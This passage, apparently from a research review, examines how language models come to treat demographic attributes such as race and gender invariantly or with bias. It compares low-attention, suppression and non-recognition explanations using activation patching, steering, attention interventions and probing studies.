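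The result is less reliable than it looks. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared every pair of identities on four measures of tone for two models, which makes 224 comparisons. About eleven of these would have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone, and they made no correction for this. They also collected only one answer to each prompt, so they couldn't measure how much the tone varies between answers to the same prompt. They present the findings as hypotheses for others to test. Even a reliable difference in hedging wouldn't show whether the advice itself had changed, because a count of cautious words can't distinguish a more tentative tone from a different recommendation.

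## The view that the model pays little attention to the attribute

The simplest explanation of counterfactual invariance is that little information about the attribute reaches the part of the model that computes the answer. If the attention heads that influence the decision give almost no weight to words such as "woman" or "Nigerian", swapping those words changes almost nothing in the later computation.

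A formula makes the claim more precise. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, measure what a token contributes to a classification by multiplying the attention weight it receives by the amount its value would move the margin between the two labels. For two mortgage applications that differ only in the name, this gives a change in the margin of

$$\Delta = \sum_h \left( w'_h c'_h - w_h c_h \right)$$

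where $w_h$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to the first name when it updates the final token, $c_h$ is how far that name would move the margin if the weight were 1, and the primes mark the second name. Suppose that only one head matters, with $c = 4$ for one name and $c' = -4$ for the other. If the head gives each name a weight of 0.01, the margin changes by 0.08. If it gives each a weight of 0.2, the margin changes by 1.6, which is enough to turn an approval with a margin of 1 into a denial. According to the low-attention view, invariant models are in the first situation. The names may have strong associations, but the heads copy too little of them to matter.

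The formula covers only the direct route from the name to the final token. For the view to hold, the indirect routes, such as the one through the income token, must also be weak. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the routes through every token it writes must be weak too.

A request for a lending decision plausibly produces queries that match the keys of credit scores and incomes. This leaves less attention weight for the name, so there is good reason to expect that weight to be low. If it is, the model needs no special mechanism for fairness.

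The view would also explain how a model can ignore gender in one question and use it in another, if different questions direct the attention heads to different words. When Yang and colleagues asked directly whether a patient was male, swapping the gender terms flipped most of the answers. The same view would explain why Llama-3.1-8B's mortgage decisions changed with the neighbourhood but not with the name, since a neighbourhood is closer to what a lender looks for.

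### Predictions for attention maps and interventions

The view makes predictions about observing attention, blocking it and raising it:

- In invariant pairs, the heads that feed the decision give little weight to the attribute. In pairs where the answer changes, they give it more.
- Blocking attention to the attribute barely moves the margin in an invariant pair. In a biased model, it brings the two answers closer together.
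- Raising attention to the attribute makes an invariant model's answers diverge, provided that the two versions of the attribute have different values to copy.

Attention maps can test the first prediction only if they show the heads that affect the decision. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) compared the attention that translation models give to feminine and masculine cues, averaged over all layers and heads. Feminine cues received more attention in every model and language, even though the comparison included only pairs in which the models resolved both genders correctly. But the averages were small and, in the paper's words, "not directly informative". Most heads have little effect on any given decision, so the average can be low even if one important head attends strongly to the attribute.

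Blocking attention links can damage the network in general, so the experiment needs a control. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how models choose between named options, blocks one kind of link in every head, either in four consecutive layers at a time or in all layers, and then blocks other kinds in the same layers for comparison. In a mortgage prompt, one could compare the effect of blocking links to the applicant's name with the effect of blocking links to an irrelevant phrase of the same length.

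Even a well-controlled experiment that blocks attention to the name would not distinguish low attention from two other explanations, because all three could leave the output unchanged. If the model doesn't recognise what the name implies, blocking attention to it changes nothing. If the model suppresses the name's effect, blocking all attention to the name may remove both the effect and the response that cancels it. Raising attention is more informative, because it should make the name affect the output if the low-attention view is correct. However, a large enough increase may also create an effect that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

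### How identity words affect answers

Several experiments support the first half of this account, in which attention carries information about identity to the answer. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) told Llama 3.2 1B to answer as one of 16 personas, such as an "Asian student" or a "good student". They used 14,024 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. For ten pairs of personas, they selected the questions that the model answered correctly under the first persona and incorrectly under the second. They then copied activations from the first run into the second to see which restored the correct answer.

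The multilayer perceptrons in layers 1 to 3 and the attention in layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects. In the first perceptron layer, patching only the identity word had nearly the same effect as patching every token. The early perceptrons had no direct effect on the output, so their influence had to pass through later components. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early perceptrons turn the identity word into a richer representation, which the middle attention layers then use.

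Some of the heads gave more attention to racial identities than to other identities. When Poonia and Jain replaced the early perceptrons' activations for a racial or colour-based persona with those for a persona like "good student", these heads paid much less attention to the identity word. The attention a word receives therefore depends partly on what the early layers have added to it. This fits the low-attention view, since a word that gains no relevant associations may also receive little attention, but it fits equally well with the view that the model fails to recognise the attribute.

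The study has limits as evidence about fairness. The identity belonged to the persona the model adopted, not to a person it was judging, and the patching covered only questions where the persona changed the answer. The racial personas also had no consistent effect on the probability of a correct answer, although some heads attended to them strongly.

Eshuijs and colleagues traced a similar path in a model that they had deliberately made unfair to certain actors. They trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and inserted actors' names into about 0.3% of the training reviews. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. On new reviews, the model relied heavily on these names:

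| Review | Accuracy with the original name | Accuracy with the misleading name |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% |

Eshuijs and colleagues then patched activations to find out how the name changed the label. The first perceptron layer enriched the name's representation, and a few attention heads in the last layers, especially one in layer 11, copied the result to the final token. They describe this as a premature decision, because label information at the name's position can't reflect the part of the review that comes after the name.

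Disabling these heads reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than a point. This is strong evidence that the heads caused most of the bias. But GPT-2 is small, and the researchers planted a much simpler association than a model would learn about race or gender from ordinary text.

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) looked for the part of a Gemma model's hidden states that represents an applicant's race, and swapped it between applicants. When the swap was made at the final token, decisions matched the prediction for the new race in up to 85% of cases for university admissions and 84% for hiring. For swaps at the last token of the name, the match rate was up to 66%, and at many other positions it was no better than chance. The model seems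 to infer race from the name and carry it to the final token. A defender of the low-attention view can accept this for decisions that race affects, but has to show that it doesn't happen when decisions are invariant to race.

### Changing the attention itself

In *Attention Speaks Volumes*, Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025) intervened directly on attention. Their prompts mention two people and ask a question about them that the prompt doesn't answer. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. An unbiased model should assign both answers the same probability. The bias ratio $b$ is the probability of the favoured candidate divided by that of the other.

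Their method, ATLAS, treats each prompt separately:

1. For each layer, average over all heads the attention that the last token gives to the favoured candidate, and pick the three layers with the highest averages.
2. In the highest of these, multiply the weights on that candidate by a factor $\lambda$. Lower $\lambda$ in steps from 1 to 0.01 for as long as $b$ keeps moving towards 1.
3. Keep the best factor, rank the remaining layers again, and repeat until three layers have been rescaled.

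The score for a set of prompts is the average of $e^{1-b}$. It is 1 if the model gives both candidates the same probability and 0.37 if it gives one twice the probability of the other. On the age questions in BBQ, a social bias benchmark, ATLAS raised the score of GPT-J, an older open model, from 0.309 to 0.746. If the ratio between the two probabilities were the same for every prompt, it would have fallen from about 2.2 to 1.3. The average gain over all the datasets was 0.313 for GPT-J and 0.127 for Llama 3.

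Rescaling the chosen layers worked better than rescaling random layers or those with less attention to the favoured candidate. Adiga and colleagues also used PASTA, an existing method, to shift attention towards the less favoured candidate. This reduced the bias in all 11 BBQ categories, though less than ATLAS did. Lowering attention to the favoured candidate and raising it to the other both affected the choice, as the low-attention view predicts for biased models.

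These experiments give less evidence about why the model had a preference. ATLAS looks for the factor that makes the candidates most nearly equal, so some improvement is built into the method. It often overshot, and GPT-J switched to the other candidate in 26% to 83% of prompts, depending on the category. A layer that gives the candidate more weight also loses more when that weight is scaled down, which may partly explain why the chosen layers worked best.

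The candidates are themselves the possible answers, which is another complication. To answer "grandfather", the model probably has to copy the word from the prompt, and weakening the link makes copying harder regardless of why it prefers that answer. By contrast, a model deciding on a mortgage never has to output the applicant's name.

Adiga and colleagues also tried choosing layers by the difference in attention between the two candidates, which they considered more intuitive. This gave worse results in every category. For age, the score was 0.609 instead of 0.746. If the bias came simply from unequal attention, choosing layers by the difference should have worked better.

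Work on individual heads suggests that the information a head copies matters as well as its attention weights. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, selected the 20 heads most sensitive to a change of pronoun in each of four small models and tested two repairs. The first switched the heads off. The second left their attention weights alone and removed from their outputs the four directions that changed most between "he" and "she". In BERT, the average gap between the probabilities of the two pronouns fell from 46 percentage points to between 21 and 27 with the first repair and to 19 with the second. The second repair therefore removed more than half of the gap without reducing attention in the selected heads.

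Jahan used the same sentence pairs to choose the heads, find the directions and measure the gap, and does not claim a causal explanation.

A few heads may also account for only part of a bias. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), replacing the outputs of the ten most biased heads with their average values reduced the measured bias in the model's choices from 34% to 27%. The remaining bias must have passed through other heads or other parts of the model.

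### Training a model to attend equally

If low or equal attention can make a model fair, it should be possible to build a fair model by controlling its attention. Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, attempted this with a method called Counterfactual Attention Regularization (CAR). Their models predict outcomes from tables of data, such as the details of a bank account application, and each column of the table plays the part that a token plays in a language model. CAR adds a penalty to the training objective:

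$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{perf}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAR}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAR}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \left\| A(x_r, s)_{:,\sigma} - A(x_r, s_i)_{:,\sigma} \right\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{perf}}$ penalises wrong predictions and $\lambda$ sets the importance of fairness. The sensitive feature's actual value is $s$, its $C$ possible values are $s_1, \dots, s_C$, and $x_r$ is all the other features. $A$ is the matrix of attention weights, and its column $\sigma$ contains the weights from every feature to the sensitive one. The penalty is zero if these weights are the same for every value of the sensitive feature.

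Dong and Quan applied CAR to a standard transformer for tables and to their own simplified design. They tested both on a million synthetic bank account applications, with the customer's age as the sensitive feature, and on 235,636 business insurance policies, with the business's credit score as the sensitive feature. The table gives the average change in the prediction on test data when only the sensitive feature changed:

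| Model | Fraud prediction | Predicted insurance claim |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.0796 | 187.49 |
| Standard transformer with CAR | 0.0647 | 55.97 |
| Simplified design | 0.0734 | 92.76 |
| Simplified design with CAR | 0.0000 | 0.00 |

The simplified design became counterfactually fair in the word-swap sense. On the fraud data, its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random fraudulent application above a random honest one) fell only from 0.8925 to 0.8910. The standard transformer remained biased despite the same penalty on its attention.

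The difference comes from the architecture. An ordinary attention head computes keys and values separately, so two inputs can receive the same weight and still pass on different information. In the mortgage example, both names received a weight of 0.2, yet the margin changed by 1.6. Dong and Quan's design represents each feature by a single number $e$, which serves as query, key and value. The weight that feature $i$ gives to the sensitive feature depends on the product $e_i e_\sigma$. Leaving normalisation aside, equal weights for every age therefore require the same $e_\sigma$ for every age, unless $e_i$ is zero. If $e_\sigma$ is the same for every age, so is the value, and the model can't distinguish the ages.

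Dong and Quan also removed the connection that normally carries a feature's own representation past the attention step, so that no information could bypass the constraint. Their result shows that a constraint on attention can produce counterfactual fairness, but it does so by erasing the differences between the groups. This is different from paying little attention to a difference that the model still represents.

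Unlike a general-purpose language model, the simplified design has a single attention head and, in the main experiments, a single attention layer. A language model also has the separate keys and values and the bypass connections that Dong and Quan had to remove. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) object that CAR depends on training a particular classifier and does not carry over to a foundation model that performs many tasks.

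### Attribution scores that resemble attention

Researchers sometimes use the word "attention" for something that they measured without looking inside the model. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, score each word of a prompt by how much it influences the output. They remove or replace words to create many variants of the prompt, measure how far the output moves each time, and fit a linear model:

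$$\min_{\theta} \sum_j w_j \left( \theta_0 + \theta^\top z_j - \Delta_j \right)^2$$

The vector $z_j$ records which words variant $j$ keeps, $\Delta_j$ is the distance between its output and the original output, and $w_j$ gives more influence to variants close to the original prompt. The fitted numbers in $\theta$ are the scores, which appear as a heatmap over the words, much like an attention map. Dehghani and colleagues often describe these scores as the model's attention, but gSMILE does not use attention weights, so it works on commercial models that people can use only through an interface.

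In a small test of gender fairness, Dehghani and colleagues asked three models about the meaning of life, then about its meaning from men's and from women's perspective. GPT-3.5 gave "women" a higher score than "men", a Claude model treated the two words more evenly, and Llama 3.1 varied more. The test used only three prompts, so it is weak evidence about the models in general. A question about women's perspective should get a different answer from one about men's, so a high score for "women" isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

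The difference between attribution maps and attention maps is important for the low-attention view. A low attribution score means that editing the word hardly changes the output. This nearly restates the invariance that needs explaining, so it is compatible with all five explanations. A low attention weight describes the model's internal computation and could help cause the invariance, although researchers disagree about how well attention weights measure influence.

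### From biased models to fair ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models or prompts in which identity affected the answer. It supports the claims that attention carries bias and that changing attention can reduce it. The low-attention view also requires that invariant models are invariant because they attend little to the attribute, which doesn't follow from this evidence. A fair model might attend strongly to a name but copy nothing relevant to the decision, or copy something that a later layer cancels. Even if fair models work in one of these ways, lowering attention would have made a biased model fairer.

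The actor study comes closest to a fair comparison. Eshuijs and colleagues also inserted random names, which had no planted association with either label. The main head in layer 11 gave these names less attention than the planted ones, and its output also favoured one label less strongly. Since both factors in the product may have been smaller, the experiment can't show that the low weight was responsible. Testing this would require raising the weight on a random name to the level of a planted one and checking whether the label changed.

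No published study appears to have done the equivalent for a counterfactually fair language model. ATLAS and PASTA altered attention where the model already had a preference, and the knockout by Floro and Benedetto cut links in prompts where cultural identity influenced the answer. Gemma's mortgage decisions would be a convenient first test because the model is openly available and its answers to the 1,500 pairs are known. Researchers could increase attention to the name in the heads that feed into the decision, do the same for an irrelevant phrase as a control, and check whether more than the original 22 pairs receive different decisions.

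## The views that the attribute is blocked inside the model or never recognised

Even if attention carries information about a name to the token where the answer forms, the decision may come out the same for both names. A made-up formula shows how. Let the margin in favour of approval be

$$M = c + b\,g - s\,g$$

Here $c$ is the effect of the credit details, and $g$ is what the model represents about the applicant's group, say 0 for one name and 1 for the other. One part of the model turns $g$ into a push of strength $b$ on the decision, and a later part pushes back with strength $s$. The two margins are equal in any of these cases:

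- The information is absent, so $g$ is the same for both names.
- The information is unused. $g$ differs between the names, but $b$ and $s$ are both zero because nothing that affects the decision reads it.
- The information is suppressed. $g$ differs and $b$ is not zero, but $s$ cancels it.

A probe can show whether $g$ differs, but it gives the same result for unused and suppressed information. To distinguish the two, researchers have to disable the later part of the model. The margins then stay equal if the information was unused and differ by $b$ if it was suppressed. A real model might block the earlier effect instead of cancelling it, but the same test would work.

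If the model never recognises the attribute, its hidden states do not represent the group, which is one way for the information to be absent.

### Race information behind equal approval rates

The most detailed evidence for suppression comes from the mortgage study by Tripathy and Buckmann, in which Gemma approved almost the same share of applications with White-associated and Black-associated names. They measured the average difference, $\mu^\ell$, between the hidden states for the two sets of names at the final token after each of the model's 48 layers. The final token is the same in both prompts, so this difference vector is zero before the first layer. Its length grew from layer to layer to about 1,200 at the penultimate layer, then fell to about 8 at the last. As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann paired names from the same racial group and got much shorter vectors, so swapping names does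 not by itself explain the growth. Something that distinguishes the two lists of names therefore reaches the final token, where the model forms its answer. It may be race, or something correlated with race in these lists, such as social class or how common the names are.

They then used the vector to steer decisions. In a random sample of 100 pairs, Gemma had approved 32 applications with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. They steered the 32 towards the Black-associated average. With the vector multiplied by 40, steering in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all of these approvals into denials, but steering in the early or late layers had little effect. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model keeps amplifying the demographic signal in its late layers but does not use it there, and that the last layer removes what is left as a fail-safe.

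Another experiment tested whether the late vectors were just accumulated noise. The researchers added the vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 at layer 24, where decisions were sensitive to steering. The vector from layer 46 flipped every approval at a strength of only 10. Overall, the vectors from layers 44 and 46 flipped more decisions than layer 24's own vector did.

### Amplification or general scale

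Hidden states get longer as they pass through a model, whatever the prompt, and any difference that stays a fixed share of the hidden state grows with them. The growth to 1,200 is therefore less dramatic than it sounds. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports this lengthening for a range of language models, and *Angular Steering* (2025) reports it for every model it tested. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), the average length in a 46-layer Gemma model rose from about 940 at the first layer to 42,900 at the last.

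Tripathy and Buckmann report that the difference vector was about 1% of the size of the hidden states both at layer 24, where the divergence begins to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks. Between those layers, the difference between the names therefore grew roughly in step with the hidden states. The earlier rise from zero to 1% shows information about the name arriving at the final token. But a constant share doesn't give the later layers a stronger signal, because each layer normalises its input before using it. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, computation in such models depends far more on a hidden state's direction than on its length.

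The drop in the last layer probably has a similar cause. Before calculating the logits, the model normalises the hidden state once more. Gemma uses a version called RMS normalisation,

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_j = \gamma_j \, \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} h_k^2}}$$

which divides each of the $n$ entries by their typical size and multiplies it by a learned factor $\gamma_j$. Tripathy and Buckmann ran Gemma with the Hugging Face software. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that for Qwen2 and Llama models, the last hidden state this software returns comes after the final normalisation, while the earlier ones come before any normalisation. If the same is true for Gemma, the fall from 1,200 to 8 compares lengths on two different scales. Suppose, for example, that the normalisation shrinks hidden states from a length of 120,000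 to 800. A difference of 1,200 then becomes 8, which is still 1% of the whole.

The cosine similarity of the paired hidden states, which measures how closely their directions agree regardless of length, is also evidence against a fail-safe. It was close to 1 in every layer but dipped in the last. If the last layer removed the difference between the names, the directions should have become more alike.

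Nor does the model need to remove the difference. The margin depends on the normalised last hidden state $h$ only through

$$M = (u_A - u_B) \cdot h$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the vectors that convert $h$ into the logits for A and B. Two hidden states can differ a great deal and still give the same margin, provided that the difference between them is at right angles to $u_A - u_B$.

Scale also complicates the experiment with vectors from late layers. Suppose hidden states are four times as long at layer 46 as at layer 24, and the difference vector is 1% of the hidden state's length at each layer. The layer 46 vector at strength 10 then adds as much as the layer 24 vector at strength 40. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) deals with the same problem across models of different sizes by making every push a fixed fraction of the hidden state's length. Without such a correction,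 the experiment shows that layer 24 is sensitive to the late vector's direction, but not that the late signal is more powerful. The placebo vectors are also hard to compare. They flipped far fewer decisions, but they were shorter, so the same strength setting produced a weaker push.

### Why steering worked in one direction

Tripathy and Buckmann tested four combinations of group and original decision, and many decisions changed in only one of them. They take this asymmetry as a sign of a directional bias that does not show in the equal approval rates. They argue that if the model handled both groups symmetrically, approved applicants from either group should be about equally likely to lose their approval when steered towards the other group.

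But a much simpler rule predicts most of the pattern. Under this rule, moving a hidden state towards the Black-associated average lowers the margin, and moving it towards the White-associated average raises the margin by the same amount.

| Name and original decision | Steered towards | Result | Prediction of the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated, approved | Black-associated average | Nearly all denied | Denials |
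| Black-associated, approved | White-associated average | Few changes | No change |
| White-associated, denied | Black-associated average | Few changes | No change |
| Black-associated, denied | White-associated average | Few changes | Approvals |

The rule fails only for denied applicants with Black-associated names, who should have gained approvals. Many of them may have been too far from approval for steering to flip the decision, since Gemma denied more than two thirds of all applications and the average margin was negative at low credit scores. Measuring how far steering moved the margin, instead of whether the decision flipped, would show whether it helped them at all. The simple rule still describes a bias, since the direction that separates Black-associated from White-associated names would lead towards denial.

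The other two models in the study also approved both groups at similar rates and showed a growing difference vector. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering changed decisions too, but mostly for applicants with Black-associated names, and the layers sensitive to steering came later. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering did not reliably flip decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of A and B fell below 0.5, which suggests steering was disrupting the model's ability to answer. The Llama result is therefore poor evidence for or against suppression.

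Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for race in Gemma with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept. At layers 12, 24, 31 and 41, they ranked the features by how strongly they varied with the applicant's race after controlling for the credit details. None of the top features was obviously connected with race. The information may be spread over many features, or an autoencoder with about 16,000 features may be too small to isolate it. The difference vector may also be a mixture of things that distinguish the names, with race only a part of it.

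The study also found that rewording the instructions or retraining a tiny part of the model could make it treat the two groups differently, although retraining could do this to any model that can tell the names apart.

None of these experiments disabled a suppressing component, so they can't distinguish suppressed information from unused information. Adding the difference vector once has roughly the same effect as changing the name does on average, but the study added at least five times that amount. At its normal size, the signal may be too weak to need suppressing, and researchers disagree about whether such large additions reveal what a model normally uses. Tripathy and Buckmann link the suppression to instruction tuning, the training that turned Gemma into an assistant, but they acknowledge that its causal role is unclear. The version of Gemma without that training isn't a useful comparison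 because it approved every application regardless of credit risk.

### Signals about expertise and gender

A direction that researchers define without reference to any demographic group gives a cleaner test. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built one from sentences about expertise. They averaged the hidden states for statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for statements by beginners. This gave an expertise vector $e$. The expertise score of a prompt is how far its last token's hidden state $h$ extends in that direction:

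$$E = h \cdot \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

They then asked three models whether to hire candidates for an IT job, using 111 CVs in which the name indicated the candidate's gender and race. Steering along the expertise vector changed the share of candidates hired:

| Model | Away from expertise | No steering | Towards expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
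| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but Fuentes and Mueller report that signals capable of changing those rates did differ between groups. Suppression predicts this pattern, but even without suppression, a small difference in the score might be too weak to change many yes-or-no answers. The score also isn't a simple measure of merit in every model, since Llama-3-8B often gave rejected candidates higher expertise scores than hired candidates.

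The same paper is inconsistent about a second task, in which users ask professional questions and mention their gender, race or income. The main text says that expertise scores respond to race and gender while the reading level of the answers largely doesn't, but the caption for these results says that neither race nor gender made a significant difference. The evidence is clearer for socioeconomic status, but the reading level changed too, so the information was not suppressed.

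A model's output can be unfair even when the signal for an attribute fades before reaching it. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four models that process both images and text on over 800 pictures of people at work whose gender was not visible. At each layer, they compared the hidden states for parts of the image with words such as "man" and "woman". Male associations grew stronger from the early layers to the late ones, while female associations peaked around the middle or somewhat later and then weakened. When forced to guess, the models called babysitters male in 72% to 97% of the images, depending on the model. Suppression can produce counterfactual invariance only if it acts on both values of an attribute. Here it seems to act only on the female associations, which would make male the default.

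### When the model reads the cue as something else

A model can't suppress the effect of an attribute that it has not recognised. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied whether models recognise race in the words "black" and "white", which can refer to races or colours. They compared the base version of Llama 3, which is trained only to predict text, with the aligned version, which is trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

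Their explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed with statements such as that black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". The implicit prompts listed the two objects and told the model to write "black" or "white" after each. Other prompts used negative and positive adjectives, or words for guilt and innocence. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the share of biased answers was as follows:

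| Type of prompt | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% | About 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | About 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated bias on the explicit prompts but increased it on the implicit ones. This seems to be because the aligned model treated "black" and "white" as colours unless something in the prompt pointed to race. When the implicit prompt included an instruction to consider the two words purely as colours, the model's bias was 93.6%, almost the same as without that instruction. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the words, it was 38.5%, below the level of random choice.

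To look for this inside the model, Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the 8-billion-parameter versions:

1. Ask the model what "something" refers to, with "race" and "color" as the possible answers, and record the probability of each.
2. Run the model on one of the association prompts and save its activations for the words "black" and "white" at a chosen layer.
3. Ask the question from step 1 again, but replace the activation for "something" at an early layer with a saved one, and record the new probabilities.
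4. Repeat this for all $L$ layers from which one can take the saved activations, and average the changes.

The average change in the probability of "race" is

$$\Delta P_{\text{race}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(P^{\ell}_{\text{patched}}(\text{race}) - P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{race})\right)$$

and the same formula with "color" gives $\Delta P_{\text{color}}$. The race-blind score is the difference between them:

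$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

If patching raises the probability of "color" by 0.10 and lowers that of "race" by 0.05, the score is 0.15. A positive score means that the activations lead the model towards colour, and a negative one means that they lead it towards race. The implicit prompts gave these scores:

| Words in the prompt | Aligned model | Base model |
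|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the aligned model, the ambiguous words had almost the same score as words the prompt described as colours, and their layer-by-layer results were very similar. Names had a strongly negative score. Whether this model represents race at all therefore depends heavily on the cue.

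Sun and colleagues take the base model's near-zero scores to mean that it represents race and colour about equally. But the score didn't change when the prompt said outright that the words were colours, and it was only slightly lower for names, so the measure seems to have failed a positive control in the base model. Perhaps that model was bad at answering the question about what "something" refers to. The difference between names and colour words within the aligned model is more convincing than the comparison between the two models.

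A second method gives some independent support. Sun and colleagues had the models describe their own activations for "black" and "white" in free text. On implicit prompts, the aligned model produced 74.4% fewer race-related descriptions than the base model. But this method also relies on each model's ability to put its activations into words, which alignment may have changed.

### Making the model recognise race

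If failure to recognise race causes the implicit bias, helping the model recognise it should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them into the implicit prompts. In the aligned 8-billion-parameter model, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the association between black and weapons fell from 90.0% to 57.5%. Replacing activations worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

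The experiment lacks an important control. An unbiased model would choose "black" for the negative word half the time, but so would a model that no longer processed the words correctly and chose at random. Substituting activations from another phrase, such as one about paint, would show whether race information reduced the bias or whether any disruption in the early layers would have done so.

Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as references to race had a larger effect, reducing biased answers to the implicit prompts to 42.4%. Training only the early layers gave almost the same result, while training only the late layers reduced the figure to 58.7%. Bias on explicit prompts also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5% with early-layer training alone. However, the answers in the training examples discussed disparities and corporate bias, so the model may have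 learned to be careful about race as well as to recognise it.

Sun and colleagues suggest that recognising race activates safety guardrails, which hold back the biased answer, but they didn't locate these guardrails. They found almost no explicit bias in the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, but they did the patching and interventions on a smaller aligned version, which initially gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts.

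One might also object that if a model processes "black" as a colour, matching the word with "revolver" doesn't reflect an association with Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. This standard is reasonable for judging possible harm to readers, but it doesn't show what the association represents inside the model.

Failing to recognise an attribute produces counterfactual invariance only if whatever the model recognises instead has the same effect on both sides of the pair. If a model processes two names simply as names, with no further associations, nothing leads it to treat their owners differently. But the words "black" and "white" have strong associations as colours, so the model still gave unequal answers when it failed to recognise race.

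### How the two accounts fit together

Tripathy and Buckmann added a race-related vector and got more denials, whereas Sun and colleagues added race-related activations and got fewer biased answers. These results may be compatible, because the studies intervened at different points. Sun and colleagues changed how the model represented an ambiguous word, mostly in early layers, and left the rest of the computation to respond. Tripathy and Buckmann steered the token where the decision forms, in layers where steering could act on it directly. A model might need to recognise race before it can suppress its effect, and the guardrails that Sun and colleagues propose are a form of such suppression. Helping that model recognise race would reduce bias, but strong enough steering later on could still override the suppression.

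The effect of alignment also depends on the cue. With names, their aligned model had a race-blind score of −0.345 on implicit prompts and −0.334 on explicit ones, compared with −0.038 and −0.042 for the base model. Taken at face value, alignment made the representation of race stronger for names and weaker for ambiguous words. Non-recognition is therefore an unlikely explanation for equal mortgage decisions when the names are as distinctive as DeShawn and Jake, and Gemma's difference vector is further evidence against it. Non-recognition remains plausible for weaker or more ambiguous cues. The low-attention view could also explain some of the name results, since a model can recognise a name where it occurs and still copy little of that information to the answer.

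### What models infer about their users

Some of the best examples of weak cues come from research on what chatbots infer about their users. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found directions in the hidden states of several open models that correspond to a user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used probes for such attributes to measure the effect of small changes in wording. It turned 48 everyday messages to Llama-3.2-3B into 520 pairs that differed in one feature, such as slang, punctuation or an emoji.

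A single emoji changed the probe's gender prediction in 15% of the relevant pairs, always from male to female. Some explicit cues had surprisingly little effect. The probe gave a neutral message a 94% probability of coming from a man, compared with 97% for "My husband and I" and 95% for "My wife and I", while "As a mum of three" only lowered the probability to about 50%. These are single phrases, and the post's author doubts that the order of the first three would hold up in a larger test. Still, a researcher who swapped "husband" for "wife" to change the user's apparent gender might find no difference in the answers because the model had barely detected the cue. Alternatively, the probe may miss information that the model holds in another form.

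In a follow-up experiment in 2026, the same author found that GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 applied income stereotypes to characters in stories but not to users who asked for help with a budget. Given only a character's name, the models wrote stories in which José had an income of around $42,000 and Wei around $111,000. When users with these names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both, and also for Emily and Lakisha.

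This pattern is equally consistent with the model suppressing the attribute and with the model never inferring it. Inferring the attribute from a name is useful when a prompt asks for a character's income, but it may not be when the prompt asks for a budget. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring the model's hidden states during the budget request, which outside researchers can't do on commercial models.

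The author tried to close this gap with a conversation that conveyed social class indirectly. One user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same question about salary, and the author asked the model to estimate their income only after it had answered. Gemini estimated the first user's income at roughly $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at around $85,000, but its salary advice had differed by less than 2%, at about $147,500 for the first and $145,000 for the second. Claude showed a similar pattern, while GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income but pointed to cues such as boarding school.

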